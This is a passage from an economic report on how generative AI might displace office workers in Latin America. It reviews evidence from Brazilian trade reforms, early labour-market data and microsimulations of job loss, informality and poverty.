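It is less clear that the trade-off applies elsewhere. *Does the Enforcement of Labor Regulations Reduce Informality?* examines a reform in Peru that led to more frequent and heavier fines for formal firms, and reports no significant effect on informality or total employment. However, the study concerns tougher rules in general, not the effect of enforcement during a sudden loss of jobs.

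*The Distributional Impacts of Trade* describes a later model of the Brazilian economy in which suppressing informal work raises productivity but leaves more people unemployed and worse off after a trade shock. A government that closes informal businesses during a wave of layoffs could therefore hurt the people who need those businesses most.

### How much of the lost pay does informal work replace?

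These are average monthly earnings by type of work from Brambilla and colleagues' survey data. They are in 2011 PPP dollars, from the last year of each survey, with the percentage of formal pay in brackets.

| | Formal employees | Informal employees | Self-employed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argentina, 2016 | $1,181 | $613 (52%) | $760 (64%) |
| Brazil, 2015 | $840 | $478 (57%) | $771 (92%) |
| Mexico, 2016 | $969 | $535 (55%) | $440 (45%) |

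In all three countries, informal employees earn a little over half as much as formal ones, close to the clerk's halved pay in the earlier example. The gap partly reflects differences in schooling, hours and occupation, so a displaced worker who takes informal work may lose less than half. Self-employed earnings vary more. In Brazil the self-employed earn almost as much on average as formal employees, but that figure includes established traders and professionals as well as people who have just started selling on the street.

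Time without work can matter as much as the pay cut. Suppose a Brazilian loses a formal job and finds informal work at 57% of the old pay. If she finds it immediately, she loses 4.3 years' worth of her old pay over the next ten years. If she first spends three years without work, she loses about six years' worth. The Brazilian evidence suggests that long gaps are common, although it doesn't show how long a typical one lasts.

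None of these robot and trade studies reports what happened to household incomes, so they can't show how many families became poor. The World Bank estimates that a household head's job loss raises the family's risk of poverty by about 22 percentage points, but this covers only the first year. In Brazil, people were still losing formal earnings two decades after the tariff cuts began, and a family that gets through the first year on savings or a spouse's wage may still become poor later.

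Informal work can absorb people who lose other jobs only when there are customers to serve. During the 2020 pandemic, informal work in Latin America shrank because lockdowns kept customers at home, and street sellers, cleaners and hairdressers lost their incomes. AI would not keep customers at home, so Brazil in the 1990s is a better guide to its effects than 2020. But if AI layoffs came during a recession, displaced workers would be looking for customers just as people were spending less.

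### From factories to offices

Robots and imports mostly displaced factory workers. AI exposure is highest among clerks, who tend to have more schooling and more often live in better-off households, so they may fare differently.

The evidence on whether schooling protects workers is mixed. Ponczek and Ulyssea find that almost all the effects of the tariff cuts fell on low-skilled workers, while Dix-Carneiro and Kovak find that the same cuts caused similar shifts into informal work at every level of education. The results may differ because Ponczek and Ulyssea calculate a separate trade shock for each skill group and stop in 2000, before much of the effect on informality had appeared. In Brambilla and colleagues' study of robots, informality rose most among workers with secondary schooling, who are probably the closest match to today's clerks. A secondary education therefore seems unlikely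 to keep a displaced clerk out of informal work. We can learn little about AI from the results for university graduates, because robots don't do their kind of work.

Office job losses would probably push fewer families into poverty than factory job losses, because more of the affected families would start well above the poverty line. But lower-paid clerks' families can be close to it, and even middle-class families might run out of savings if displaced clerks were out of work for as long as many Brazilians were in the 1990s.

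Brazil's tariff cuts also hurt people whose industries faced no foreign competition. Workers who started out in services and other sheltered industries spent 5.7 fewer months in formal jobs by 2010, more than half the loss among workers in industries that competed with imports. Before the cuts, workers in sheltered industries had often moved into factory jobs, which then became harder to find. This supports the concern that AI could harm households whose work it can't do, though the harm would probably spread from offices rather than factories, and reach shops, construction and other jobs that former clerks might look for.

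The research on American robots also suggests that the barriers that may slow AI in Latin American firms don't protect people who work for foreign customers. A call centre in Bogotá that answers calls for an American bank could lose its contract if the bank installs AI in the US. Colombian factory workers faced the same kind of competition from American robots when Colombia had hardly any robots.

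Unlike competing imports, AI can also help Latin American firms, because they can use it themselves. Muñoz-Morales and Bonilla (2022), in *Import Competition, Foreign Inputs, and Labor Adjustment in a Developing Country*, studied Colombian tariff cuts that made both competing products and business supplies from the US cheaper. Competing imports destroyed about as many jobs as cheaper supplies created, and the new jobs included service work for people without a university education, as new firms opened. If AI works mainly as a cheap input, it could create jobs too, although AI can do some of its buyers' own work, which machine parts rarely can.

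The comparison with AI is weakest on timing. Brazil's losses grew as factories wore out and investors went elsewhere. An insurance office has little machinery to wear out, so the damage from AI might stop growing sooner. It might also arrive faster, because a firm can install software without building anything. The first few years may still be a poor guide to the total. In Brazil, the gap in informal work between harder-hit regions and the rest was wider 15 years after the tariff cuts ended than after five.

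## What has AI done to jobs and earnings so far?

Brazil's tariff cuts took more than a decade to do most of their damage, and ChatGPT has been public for only four years. Few researchers have measured what AI has done to jobs in Latin America, and most of their data end in 2025. Young Brazilians from the groups most exposed to generative AI seem to have lost ground in both employment and pay. Freelancers who sell writing, translation or code online have lost a lot of work. For most other workers in the region, the available figures aren't yet enough to separate the effects of AI from those of an ordinary slowdown.

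### Young workers in Brazil

The most direct evidence comes from Brazil's national household survey. In *Inteligência artificial generativa e mercado de trabalho no Brasil*, Duque used an ILO exposure index to compare more and less exposed people from early 2022 to mid-2025. He could not simply follow exposed occupations over time, because AI may change who works in them. If a clerk loses her job and starts selling food, the next survey records her as a food seller, so her job loss doesn't show up in the data on clerks.

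Duque therefore fixed each person's exposure at its level before ChatGPT. He estimated how likely people were to work in a highly exposed occupation in the third quarter of 2022, given their age, sex, schooling, race, state and whether they lived in a town. He then gave everyone in the later surveys, employed or not, the probability for their profile.

Suppose that in urban São Paulo, young women with secondary schooling had a 30% chance of working in a highly exposed occupation, and young men with primary schooling had a 5% chance. If the women's employment rate then fell by 1 percentage point and the men's rose by 1 point, the women's rate would have fallen by 2 points relative to the men's, for a 25-point difference in exposure. The estimated effect under this method would be −8 points for going from a 0% to a 100% chance of working in a highly exposed occupation.

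Among people aged 18 to 29, the more exposed profiles became steadily less likely to have a job, relative to the less exposed ones, through 2024 and 2025. Their relative pay also fell. For people aged 30 to 59, the effects on employment were close to zero. The effects on pay were also close to zero until the most recent quarters, when they turned slightly negative. Duque shows these results in charts and does not state how large the effects are.

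The result is less certain than the charts suggest because exposure here depends heavily on schooling, and the model holds the value of schooling constant over time. If a higher minimum wage raised the pay of less educated young people, for example, AI would appear to have lowered the relative pay of those with secondary schooling.

The other problem is the correction for earlier trends. Duque estimated how each age group's employment was already changing before ChatGPT and subtracted that trend from the later results. But he estimated it from only three quarters, in a year when Brazil was still recovering from the pandemic, and extended it over the next eleven. An error of 0.2 points per quarter would grow to 2.2 points by mid-2025, producing a steadily widening gap like the one he found.

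The pattern is similar in the US. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers, but this gap also shrinks once the paper accounts for the education that occupations require.

Duque uses a Brazilian survey that, unlike the American data, includes informal workers, so a young man who leaves an office job to sell phone accessories still counts as employed. The fall in employment is therefore a fall in work of any kind, and some of the fall in pay could come from people who moved into worse jobs.

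In Brazil, 30 million people, or 29.6% of workers, are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI. The summary above Duque's article says the technology affects them, but his estimates do not suggest that 30 million people have lost jobs or earnings.

Data on Brazilian job advertisements are more encouraging. PwC's *Barômetro de Empregos de IA 2026* (2026) reports that employers posted about 2.7 times as many advertisements in 2025 as in 2021, in both the most exposed and the least exposed quarters of occupations. Between 2024 and 2025, advertisements fell in every group except the most exposed one. These figures are consistent with Duque's findings, because employers could be advertising for experienced accountants while taking on fewer trainees. The comparison also starts in a pandemic year, and some of the growth probably reflects recruitment moving online.

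Employers report little change, although very few have answered surveys. In a 2024 survey for *Generative AI and the transformation of Work in Latin America*, a 2025 study of Brazil, 14 of 23 companies said that generative AI had not affected their payroll, and one said that it had reduced it. A company that had stopped replacing people who left might well have answered "no effect".

### Mexico, Chile and the region's job advertisements

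No comparable study seems to have appeared yet for Mexico, Chile, Colombia or Argentina. National figures for Mexico and Chile show young people losing formal jobs, but they don't separate occupations exposed to AI from the rest.

In Mexico, formal employment fell among people under 45 in late 2025, according to Banco BASE, a Mexican bank. The service sector meanwhile added 422,000 informal workers. A general slowdown explains these figures better than AI does, because formal employment also fell in industry, where AI can do much less of the work, and only farming and other primary activities gained formal jobs. AI could in principle have caused some of the change by pushing office workers into informal services. According to PwC (2026), the occupations most exposed to AI have the most job advertisements in Mexico, but that does not show whether employers are advertising fewer of these jobs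 than before.

Chile's figures differ more by age. The Santiago university UDD (2026) reports that informal employment grew by almost 114,000 jobs (4.7%) in a year, while formal employment fell by about 42,000 (0.6%). The number of workers aged 18 to 34 fell by 90,000, and 86% of the jobs they lost, or about 77,000, were formal. That is more than the country's total formal loss, so other age groups must have gained about 36,000 formal jobs.

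If AI mainly stopped firms from hiring beginners, it would produce this pattern, but so would an ordinary slowdown, because firms usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. The number of young workers also falls when there are fewer young people. Chile's employment survey records occupations, so researchers could check whether the missing jobs were office jobs.

The widest source on hiring is a set of 6.2 million online job advertisements from 15 countries, which Azuara and Jaramillo (2025) collected from Google Jobs between April 2022 and June 2025 for *¿Qué trabajos se están creando en América Latina?*. The set averages about 163,000 advertisements a month, but the monthly count dropped below 150,000 in the first half of 2024 and reached lows of around 70,000 around the start of 2025. Azuara and Jaramillo suggest that a slowing economy or weaker demand for new staff may explain the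 decline. A change in which websites Google searches would also alter the count.

Administrative, sales and service jobs still dominate these advertisements, although many of them are highly exposed to AI. Azuara and Jaramillo have already matched each advertisement to an O*NET occupation, so researchers could add American exposure scores without a crosswalk. A much larger fall in advertisements for clerks than for cooks and mechanics would be better evidence of an AI effect than the overall decline.

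### What payroll records miss

Payroll and social security records appeal to researchers because they cover millions of people, are available quickly and don't rely on anyone's memory. But they include only jobs that an employer has registered. The table shows how the clerk from the earlier example would appear in these records and in a household survey after he left the insurance company.

| What he does next | Payroll records | Household survey |
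| --- | --- | --- |
| Joins another insurer | Employed | Employed, formal |
| Keeps the books for a small shop, unregistered | Disappears | Employed, informal |
| Looks for work and finds none | Disappears | Unemployed |
| Retires | Disappears | Outside the workforce |

Suppose an insurer dismisses 100 clerks. Sixty find informal work at half their old pay, and 40 find nothing. Together the clerks have lost 70% of their earnings, but payroll records omit informal work, so they show all 100 as having left employment and lost all their wages. Most of their families are probably worse off, but by less than the records imply.

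The records are even less informative about people nobody hired, such as the electrician's daughter in the earlier example. If she sells food because she can't find office work, the only trace there is a lower number of new young employees. This matters because Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute most of the American gap to reduced hiring rather than dismissals.

The data come from ADP, a payroll processing company. The sample covers only full-time workers and includes few firms with fewer than ten employees. This leaves out a modest part of the workforce in the US, where informal work is much rarer than in Latin America. A similar dataset for Latin America would leave out at least half of the region's workers and most of the jobs a displaced clerk is likely to take.

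Payroll records can also count existing jobs as new. Mexico recently began to register platform workers, such as drivers and couriers, with its social security institute. BBVA Research (2026) calculates that formal employment in January 2026 would have been 147,000 lower without them. Annual growth was 0.9% with these workers and 0.3% without them, so two thirds of the apparent growth came from registering existing work.

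This could easily mislead a study of AI, because drivers have low exposure scores and clerks have high ones. A researcher who used the Mexican records to compare the two groups around the time of the reform would see formal employment jump among drivers but not among clerks, and the gap would look as if AI had harmed clerks.

Household surveys capture informal work but have smaller samples, and they don't always agree with official records even about formal jobs. Clapes UC, a research centre at Chile's Catholic University, found that the country's labour surveys showed a stronger recovery in formal employment in the second quarter of 2025 than its unemployment insurance records did.

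Combining the two types of data would help. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard linked a large survey about ChatGPT use to official registers in Denmark, so they know which workers use AI and what they earn. Linking the same kinds of data in Peru would still miss anyone who moved into informal work. Brazil's household survey could help fill this gap because it interviews the same homes for five quarters in a row. Duque used it as a series of separate snapshots. Following individuals would show whether young office workers who left their jobs moved into informal work, kept looking for work, or went back to studying, though only for about a year.

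### Work sold to clients abroad

The clearest losses since ChatGPT's launch are among people who sell services online, often to clients in other countries, but estimates of the size of the losses vary widely. Gmyrek and colleagues cite Demirci and colleagues, who found that postings for tasks such as writing and coding fell by 21% relative to postings for more manual work. Demand for image creation fell similarly once AI tools could make pictures. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) cites Hui and colleagues, who found that freelancers in the most affected occupations received 2% fewer orders and earned 5% less. The first study measured a platform's postings and the second measured freelancers' own orders and earnings, so their figures are not directly comparable.

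The type of work seems to matter more than whether people do it online. Teutloff and colleagues, also cited by Gmyrek and colleagues, found that demand fell sharply for writers and translators but grew in occupations that AI complements or barely touches. In American data, Hampole and colleagues found that demand for workers falls as the average exposure of their tasks rises, but increases when exposure is uneven across those tasks. That supports the ILO–NASK index's use of both the average and the spread. A designer who can hand routine drafts to AI and spend more time with clients is in a better position than a translator whose every task AI can do.

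Most freelancers are self-employed and therefore informal under the productive definition, but being informal evidently did not protect them once their clients had AI. However, none of these studies gives a separate figure for Latin America, and work that disappears from one marketplace may have moved to another site.

Call centres also sell much of their work abroad, but the evidence on them is weaker. In interviews for *Voices of change*, people in the industry describe new skill requirements and disputes over the pace of work and job quality. The roughly 60 interviews, completed by May 2025, covered four industries and can't show how many jobs call centres have cut. The freelance results are also a poor guide to call centres, because someone who needs a logo can switch to AI the same day, while a bank that wants to replace a call centre has to connect the new system to its accounts, test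 it, and often wait for a contract to end.

### Advice for small businesses

In the best-known trial of AI help for small firms in a poorer country, by Otis and colleagues in Kenya, an AI adviser helped strong businesses and harmed weak ones. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* reports that results improved by 0.20 standard deviations for entrepreneurs who were already doing well and worsened by 0.11 for those who were doing badly. If the two groups were equally large, the average gain would be only about 0.05, and reporting only that average would hide the harm.

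If the daily profits of small shops had a standard deviation of $10, strong owners would gain $2 a day and weak ones would lose $1.10. A family of four living on $34 a day from a struggling shop, or $8.50 each, would drop to about $8.23 each, just below the poverty line. A family of four living on $60 a day would barely notice the loss.

Trials in offices often find the opposite. Duque notes that AI tends to help less experienced workers most when the task is well defined, such as drafting a letter. A shop owner, by contrast, has to judge which suggestions suit her customers, and if her business is weak she has little room for mistakes. Advice that works for an established grocer, such as buying in bulk, could leave a street seller with unsold stock and no cash. The Kenyan result is therefore a reason to test such tools on struggling businesses in Latin America before promoting them as a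 way out of poverty.

### Low-paid work for AI companies

AI has also created work, though much of it pays badly. Companies that build AI need people to label images, record speech and check what the models produce. In *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) surveyed these data workers through the online platforms where they find tasks. Amounts are in US dollars at market exchange rates, so they can't be compared directly with the $8.30 line.

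| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People surveyed | 220 | 477 | 214 |
| Years | 2021–22 | 2023 | 2021–22 |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | $83 | $112 | $70 |
| Data work is the main income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
| Spend the earnings on necessities | 20% | 34% | 68% |
| Have a university degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |
| Women | 30% | 64% | 36% |

The samples are not representative because nobody knows how many data workers there are or who they are. The Argentine and Venezuelan surveys took place before ChatGPT's release, and the Brazilian one only weeks after it, so they can't show how generative AI has since changed the work or the pay.

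Brazilian respondents spent about 15 and a half hours a week on data work and earned roughly $1.70 an hour. In an earlier international survey by Berg and colleagues, platform workers earned an average of $4.70 an hour in North America and $1.33 in Africa. These averages are misleading because a few people earn a lot and many earn almost nothing. In Argentina, about a third of respondents earned close to nothing.

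In Argentina, data work is mostly a sideline that brings in dollars while inflation erodes local wages, and more than half of respondents save what they earn. In Venezuela, where the average wage was $138 a month, engineers and other graduates do data work full time because local jobs pay so little.

Brazil's data workers are more like the households this report is mainly about. Their household income averaged $359 a month, about a third below the average that Tubaro and colleagues give for the population, so the $112 from data work is a substantial share of that income. Most are women, as are nearly three quarters of respondents with no other job. Almost two thirds of the women look after children. Many chose the work because they can do it at home between other tasks.

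Displaced clerks know how to use a computer and often have the schooling for data work, but it would replace little of their pay. In Argentina, the average registered employee earned $614 a month, over seven times what the average data worker made. Working longer hours may not close the gap, because the supply of tasks is unpredictable. Foreign clients post tasks during their own working day, so more than a quarter of the Brazilian data workers start in the early hours of the morning to get them.

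## How many people could AI push into poverty?

The early evidence on AI and jobs doesn't show how many families AI has made poor, so economists have to simulate the effect. Using the same household surveys they used to measure exposure, Ciaschi and colleagues simulated 10% or 25% of workers losing their jobs and recalculated everyone's earnings. When 10% lose their jobs, the share of workers who earn less than the poverty line rises by about one percentage point if the displaced find informal work, and by about ten points if they find no work.

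Ciaschi and colleagues describe the effects on poverty and inequality as modest. But their result depends much more on what displaced workers do next than on which jobs AI can do, and they measure individual workers' earnings, not household income.

### The steps of the simulation

A microsimulation starts with real people in a survey, changes their incomes one by one, and then recomputes statistics such as the poverty rate. This one has four steps:

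1. Choose how many workers lose their jobs. The 10% and 25% are round numbers, not forecasts.
2. Divide the losses among occupations according to how many people work in each one and how exposed it is. The paper sets out this step with the C-AIOE and reports results for both the AIOE and the C-AIOE.
3. Give the displaced workers new earnings. In one scenario they all become unemployed and earn nothing. In the other they all find informal work.
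4. Recompute average earnings, inequality and the share of low-earning workers, meaning those who earn less than the poverty line.

The formula for the second step is:

occupation's share of all job losses = (its share of employment × its score) ÷ (the sum of that product over all occupations)

For the third step, Ciaschi and colleagues estimate informal pay with Mincer regressions, which predict the logarithm of a person's wage from characteristics such as schooling and experience. The insurance clerk from the earlier example earns $22 a day. Suppose the regression for all workers predicts $20 for him, and 60% of workers do worse than he does relative to their own predictions. The regression for informal workers predicts $11 for him. If the informal worker at the 60th percentile by the same measure earns 10% more than predicted, the clerk's simulated pay is $12.10.

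The simulation assumes that whatever makes a clerk relatively well paid would also make him a relatively well-paid informal worker. If part of his pay comes from knowing his employer's systems, his simulated informal wage is too high.

### The results

These are the shares of low-earning workers when the AIOE is used to determine who loses a job. The seven countries, whose surveys all have detailed occupation codes, are Chile, Ecuador, El Salvador, Honduras, Peru, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay.

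| | Before | 10% become unemployed | 10% become informal | 25% become informal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven countries | 9.8% | 19.9% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| Broader group with two-digit codes | 9.8% | 19.6% | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Chile | 4.0% | 13.4% | 4.3% | Nearly 5% |

The paper calls this share "vulnerability", although it does not measure the vulnerable households described earlier.

Most of the unemployment result follows from the assumption that displaced workers earn nothing. Someone with no earnings is below any poverty line, so if 10% of workers lose their jobs, the share below the line rises by about ten points, minus the displaced workers who were already below it. If 25% lose their jobs, Chile's share rises to 28%.

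The informal scenario is more informative because only some displaced workers stay above the poverty line. Oddly, in the seven countries a 10% shock adds 1.1 points to the poverty rate but a 25% shock adds only 1.7, when a proportional increase would be about 2.7. Average earnings do fall roughly in proportion, by just under 3% and about 7%.

In reality, some displaced workers would find informal work and others would find none. If they split evenly, a 10% shock would raise the share of low-earning workers in the seven countries to about 15%. The simulated shocks are also large compared with current estimates of what AI could automate. The World Bank estimates that 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk. Scaled down to that size, the shock would add about 4.5 percentage points to the share of low-earning workers if nobody found work and about half a point if everybody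 found informal work.

Inequality follows the same pattern. Ciaschi and colleagues measure it with the Gini coefficient of earnings, which is 0 if everyone earns the same and 1 if one person earns everything. When 10% of workers become unemployed, the average Gini in the seven countries rises from 0.415 to 0.476. Among those who still have jobs, the Gini falls slightly.

When displaced workers become informal instead, the Gini coefficient hardly changes. With the C-AIOE, it goes from 0.415 to 0.414 after a 10% shock and to 0.418 after a 25% shock. In Chile, where many skilled workers have jobs that AI is likely to complement, more of the losses fall on low earners, and the Gini rises from 0.437 to 0.439 after the smaller shock and 0.441 after the larger one. With the AIOE, inequality in the seven countries falls slightly in the informal scenario even though the share of low-earning workers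 rises, so a stable Gini doesn't mean that poverty is stable.

### Why the losses are almost the same in every occupation

The formula for dividing job losses can be simplified. Employment cancels out, which leaves:

share of an occupation's workers who lose their jobs = size of the shock × (occupation's score ÷ average score)

General clerks have an AIOE of 6.40 and the regional average is 5.89, so a 10% shock displaces 10% × 6.40 ÷ 5.89 = 10.9% of clerks. It displaces 10% × 5.33 ÷ 5.89 = 9.0% of cleaners. On the GBB index, where the average is 0.273, the same shock would displace 10% × 0.70 ÷ 0.273 = 25.6% of clerks and 10% × 0.11 ÷ 0.273 = 4.0% of cleaners.

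The table extends this to other occupations and indices. These rates are calculated from the paper's published scores and 14-country averages, and do not appear in the paper itself.

| Share displaced by a 10% shock | AIOE | C-AIOE | GENOE | GBB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General and keyboard clerks | 10.9% | 12.4% | 24.2% | 25.6% |
| Sales workers | 10.4% | 11.0% | 14.6% | 13.9% |
| Teachers | 10.9% | 9.9% | 6.0% | 13.9% |
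| Drivers and mobile plant operators | 9.7% | 9.2% | 10.7% | 7.3% |
| Building trades | 9.3% | 8.8% | 5.7% | 4.4% |
| Cleaners and helpers | 9.0% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 4.0% |

Estimates based on the AIOE make bricklayers almost as likely as clerks to lose their jobs to AI. Out of every 100 displaced workers, about 20 would come from elementary occupations such as cleaning and farm labour, and only 7 from clerical work. With the GBB scores, 10 would come from elementary occupations and 15 from clerical work.

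This happens because the AIOE has no meaningful zero. The ratio of any two of its scores is always close to 1. Subtracting 5 from every score would leave the ranking of occupations unchanged, but the simulation would then displace 15.7% of clerks and 3.7% of cleaners. An index that can only rank occupations can't be used to estimate how many times more likely a clerk is to lose her job than a cleaner.

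Ciaschi and colleagues anticipate part of the problem and describe a variant that raises each score to a power greater than 1, so that displacement grows faster than exposure. Squaring the AIOE would help very little, because it would make clerks 44% more likely than cleaners to lose their jobs, up from 20%. Matching the ratio in the GBB scores would take a power of about 10.

The published results may use some version of this, because they are steeper than the simple formula allows. In the unemployment scenario, Chile's top tenth of earners loses about 13% of its earnings and the bottom tenth about 8%. With AIOE scores between 5 and 7, the simple formula limits displacement in every occupation there to between 8.4% and 11.7%. Even so, the 8% to 13% range is far narrower than the GBB range in the table.

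A check on the Gini coefficient shows that the exposure scores matter little. If a share p of workers, chosen at random, lost all their earnings, the Gini would rise from G to p + (1 − p) × G. The last column of the table applies this formula, which uses no information about AI.

| 10% of workers become unemployed | Gini before | Gini in the simulation | Gini if the losses were random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
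| Seven countries | 0.415 | 0.476 | 0.474 |
| Broader group | 0.431 | 0.489 | 0.488 |
| Chile | 0.437 | 0.489 | 0.493 |

### Where the "modest" effect comes from

The simulation therefore comes close to estimating what would happen if a random tenth of Latin American workers lost their jobs, so its modest effects are not evidence that AI exposure is spread in a way that protects the poor.

A shock concentrated on clerks could push more or fewer people into poverty than one that also hit workers such as cleaners. Clerks tend to earn more than cleaners, so fewer of them would drop below the poverty line after the same pay cut. But they are also more likely to have formal jobs, so they have more to lose by becoming informal. Ciaschi and colleagues report that limiting job losses to the most exposed occupations does not substantially change their results. They don't publish the figures, but the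 finding suggests that which workers lose their jobs matters less to this measure than what they earn afterwards.

The informal pay in this scenario is fairly generous. In Chile, average earnings fall by 11.2% when 10% of workers lose all their earnings, so those workers had earned 11.2% of the total. When they become informal instead, average earnings fall by about 3%, so they lose about a quarter of their pay (3 ÷ 11.2). By comparison, informal employees in the region's larger economies earn only a little over half as much as formal ones.

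One reason for the gap is that some of the displaced workers were already informal. In Chile, the 10% shock raises the informal share of workers by only 7.5 points, from 26.1% to 33.6%, so about a quarter of the displaced workers already had informal jobs. In the region as a whole, where about half of workers are informal, that share would be close to half. The simulation moves these already informal workers to other informal jobs with much the same expected pay. If AI mostly displaced formal office workers, the average loss per displaced worker would be larger.

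### A worker's pay and a family's income

The clerk's simulated pay of $12.10 a day is well above the poverty line for one person, so the simulation doesn't count him as low-earning. But he lives with two children and his partner, an electrician who earns $16 a day. The couple would have $28.10 a day, or $7.03 for each of the four, which is below the current poverty line of $8.30.

The error can also go the other way, because some low earners don't live in poor households. A student from a well-off family who earns $5 a day by tutoring counts as low-earning, but her family would hardly notice if she lost that income.

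In Latin America the first kind of error is probably more important, because one wage often supports several people. Only 9.8% of workers in the seven countries earn less than the poverty line before any shock, yet about a quarter of the region's people live in poor households. The surveys also record household income, so researchers could rerun the simulation and add up each family's earnings after the job losses. Until someone does, the rise from 9.8% to 10.9% is very weak evidence of how many households would become poor.

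### Errors in both directions

Ciaschi and colleagues call the exercise "highly conjectural" and present it as a warning about what could happen if displacement dominates, not as a forecast. In their simulation, only the displaced workers' earnings change. The table shows the likely direction of the error from each omission.

| Left out of the simulation | Likely effect on the poverty estimate |
| --- | --- |
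| Informal pay falls as newcomers arrive | Too low |
| Employers cut the pay of workers who keep their jobs | Too low |
| Displaced workers spend a long time without work before they find an informal job | Too low in the informal scenario |
| Another member of the family starts to work | Too high |
| The family receives transfers, a pension or severance pay | Too high |
| AI raises productivity, lowers prices or creates new jobs | Too high |

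Lower informal pay could matter as much as the job losses. Where half of all workers are informal, a 10% shock moves about 5% of the workforce from formal to informal jobs, making the informal workforce a tenth larger. In the earlier calculation with the equation of Montes-Rojas and colleagues, that lowers informal pay by 3 to 9%, depending on what happens to prices. Informal workers earn roughly half as much as formal ones, so average earnings across the economy would fall by another 1 to 3%, compared with just under 3% in the simulation. This extra loss would fall mostly on informal workers whose own jobs AI can't do, and many of them live close to the poverty line.

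Pay cuts for workers who keep their jobs could matter as much as displacement. A 3% cut for the 90% of workers who aren't displaced would reduce average earnings about as much as the whole informal scenario does. If higher productivity instead raised their pay by 3%, that would roughly cancel the scenario's loss in average earnings, although the gains would go to different people.

Families can respond to a lost wage, and the first two "too high" rows probably matter most in the first months. A second earner can help only if there is work to find, and transfers reach some families much more than others.

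### Brazil with barriers to adoption

For Brazil, Ciaschi and colleagues also ran a version that lowered the exposure scores to account for barriers to adoption, using the formula described earlier at full strength. In this version, average earnings in the top tenth fall by 3.1% after a 10% shock, instead of 3.3%. Because the upper tenths lose slightly less, inequality rises slightly more.

The difference is small partly because the adjustment is small. The test also assumes that 10% of the workforce is displaced in both versions, so the barriers only change who loses a job. In reality, the barriers would probably also reduce the number of jobs that AI replaces. To represent that, the test would need a smaller shock in Brazil than in a rich country, say 6% instead of 10%, but nobody knows the right figure.

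### Simulations that count jobs

Other recent estimates for the region mostly count jobs or output. According to El Imparcial's *Más de 5 millones de jóvenes podrían perder su empleo* (2026), more than 5 million young people could lose their jobs if AI replaced 10% of positions, and Latin America is among the regions that might suffer most. The 10% is an assumption, as in Ciaschi and colleagues' work, and the number of lost jobs follows from it.

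An older simulation by the Brazilian university FGV and Microsoft, reported in Jornal do Tocantins' *Uso de inteligência artificial elevará desemprego no País*, compared three rates of AI adoption in Brazil. In the worst case, unemployment among less skilled workers rose by 5.14 percentage points, while the number of skilled jobs could grow by up to 1.56 points. Exposure indices now rate office workers as more exposed than less skilled workers, which is a good reason not to base a poverty estimate on a single guess about who will lose work.

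In *Estructura productiva, exposición a la IA y resiliencia laboral*, Cafferata (2026) estimates how many jobs new investment could add in Argentina while AI spreads: 248,000 in the pessimistic scenario, 357,000 in the central one and 518,000 in the optimistic one, provided that the investment happens. A 10% shock would displace well over a million Argentine workers, so even the optimistic figure would replace less than half of the lost jobs. The new jobs would replace a much larger share of those lost in a 2 or 3% shock. Cafferata doesn't estimate poverty, and a displaced receptionist in Buenos Aires might not be able to take a job that investment creates in another province.

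### Simulations with gains and changing wages

Simulations that include productivity gains tend to find that richer countries and better-paid people receive most of those gains. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study, uses a multi-sector model of the world economy to estimate that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation for AI and better access to it would narrow the gap but probably not close it. The model compares countries, so it can't show which families within Brazil or Peru would gain.

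AI's gains for Latin America look small so far relative to its population. In a presentation for the UN's regional commission, ECLAC, Rovira (2026) estimates that AI adds more than $5 billion a year to output in both Brazil and Mexico. Divided equally among Brazil's more than 200 million people, $5 billion would be about $25 per person a year, or seven cents a day. That would lift very few families over the poverty line of $8.30 a day, even allowing for Brazil's lower prices, and the gains will probably not be shared equally.

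Data on actual AI use also suggest that the gains go to relatively few people. Another IMF study, *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), uses data from January 2025 to February 2026 to value the time AI saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. In developing economies, however, use seems largely confined to a small group of professionals, and it is lower where English is not an official language, as in almost all of Latin America. Because Ciaschi and colleagues leave out gains, their estimates are therefore probably more distorted for the middle class than for poor households, at least for now.

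Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) explain in *AI Adoption and Inequality* why AI could either raise or lower inequality. Earlier automation mainly replaced middle- and lower-paid workers. AI can replace some high earners too, which on its own would make wages more equal. But AI often complements high earners' tasks, and high earners own more shares and other capital, whose returns rise when firms automate. In their model, the wealth gap grows most when firms can choose how much AI to adopt, because replacing expensive work saves the most money.

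The study isn't about Latin America, but it identifies an effect that the microsimulation can't capture. Ciaschi and colleagues change only earnings from work, so their Gini coefficients would miss any rise in profits. Poor and vulnerable families own little capital and would get almost none of those profits directly. The World Bank also warns that AI could widen inequality within countries unless governments act, but gives no estimate for households.

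*Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026) finds larger effects using a very different method. It simulates the Chinese labour market, with language models making the decisions of individual workers. Over five rounds of AI shocks, the average annual pay of the top tenth rises from 247,000 to 379,000 yuan, and the Gini coefficient also rises. The number of workers in highly exposed occupations falls from 180 to 1. Nearly all of them must have found other work, because total employment falls only from 935 to 926.

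In the Chinese simulation, inequality comes mainly from changes in pay, whereas in Ciaschi and colleagues' harsher scenario it comes mainly from unemployment. A whole group of occupations nearly disappears within five rounds, which suggests that the simulated workers switch jobs much too easily. After Brazil's tariff cuts, people often spent years without finding new work. The simulation is better treated as an example of how to include wage changes than as an estimate of their size.

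### Where the middle goes

The microsimulation could be more realistic if it used studies of actual job moves to decide where each displaced worker goes, instead of sending everyone to the same place. *Exposure to Artificial Intelligence and Occupational Mobility* (2024), an IMF study of Britain and Brazil, finds that university graduates tend to move upwards, and that young graduates' moves usually come with higher pay. Brazilians without a degree are much more likely to go from well-paid jobs that AI could replace to less exposed jobs. These moves happened too early for AI to have caused many of them, but they show the paths that already exist.

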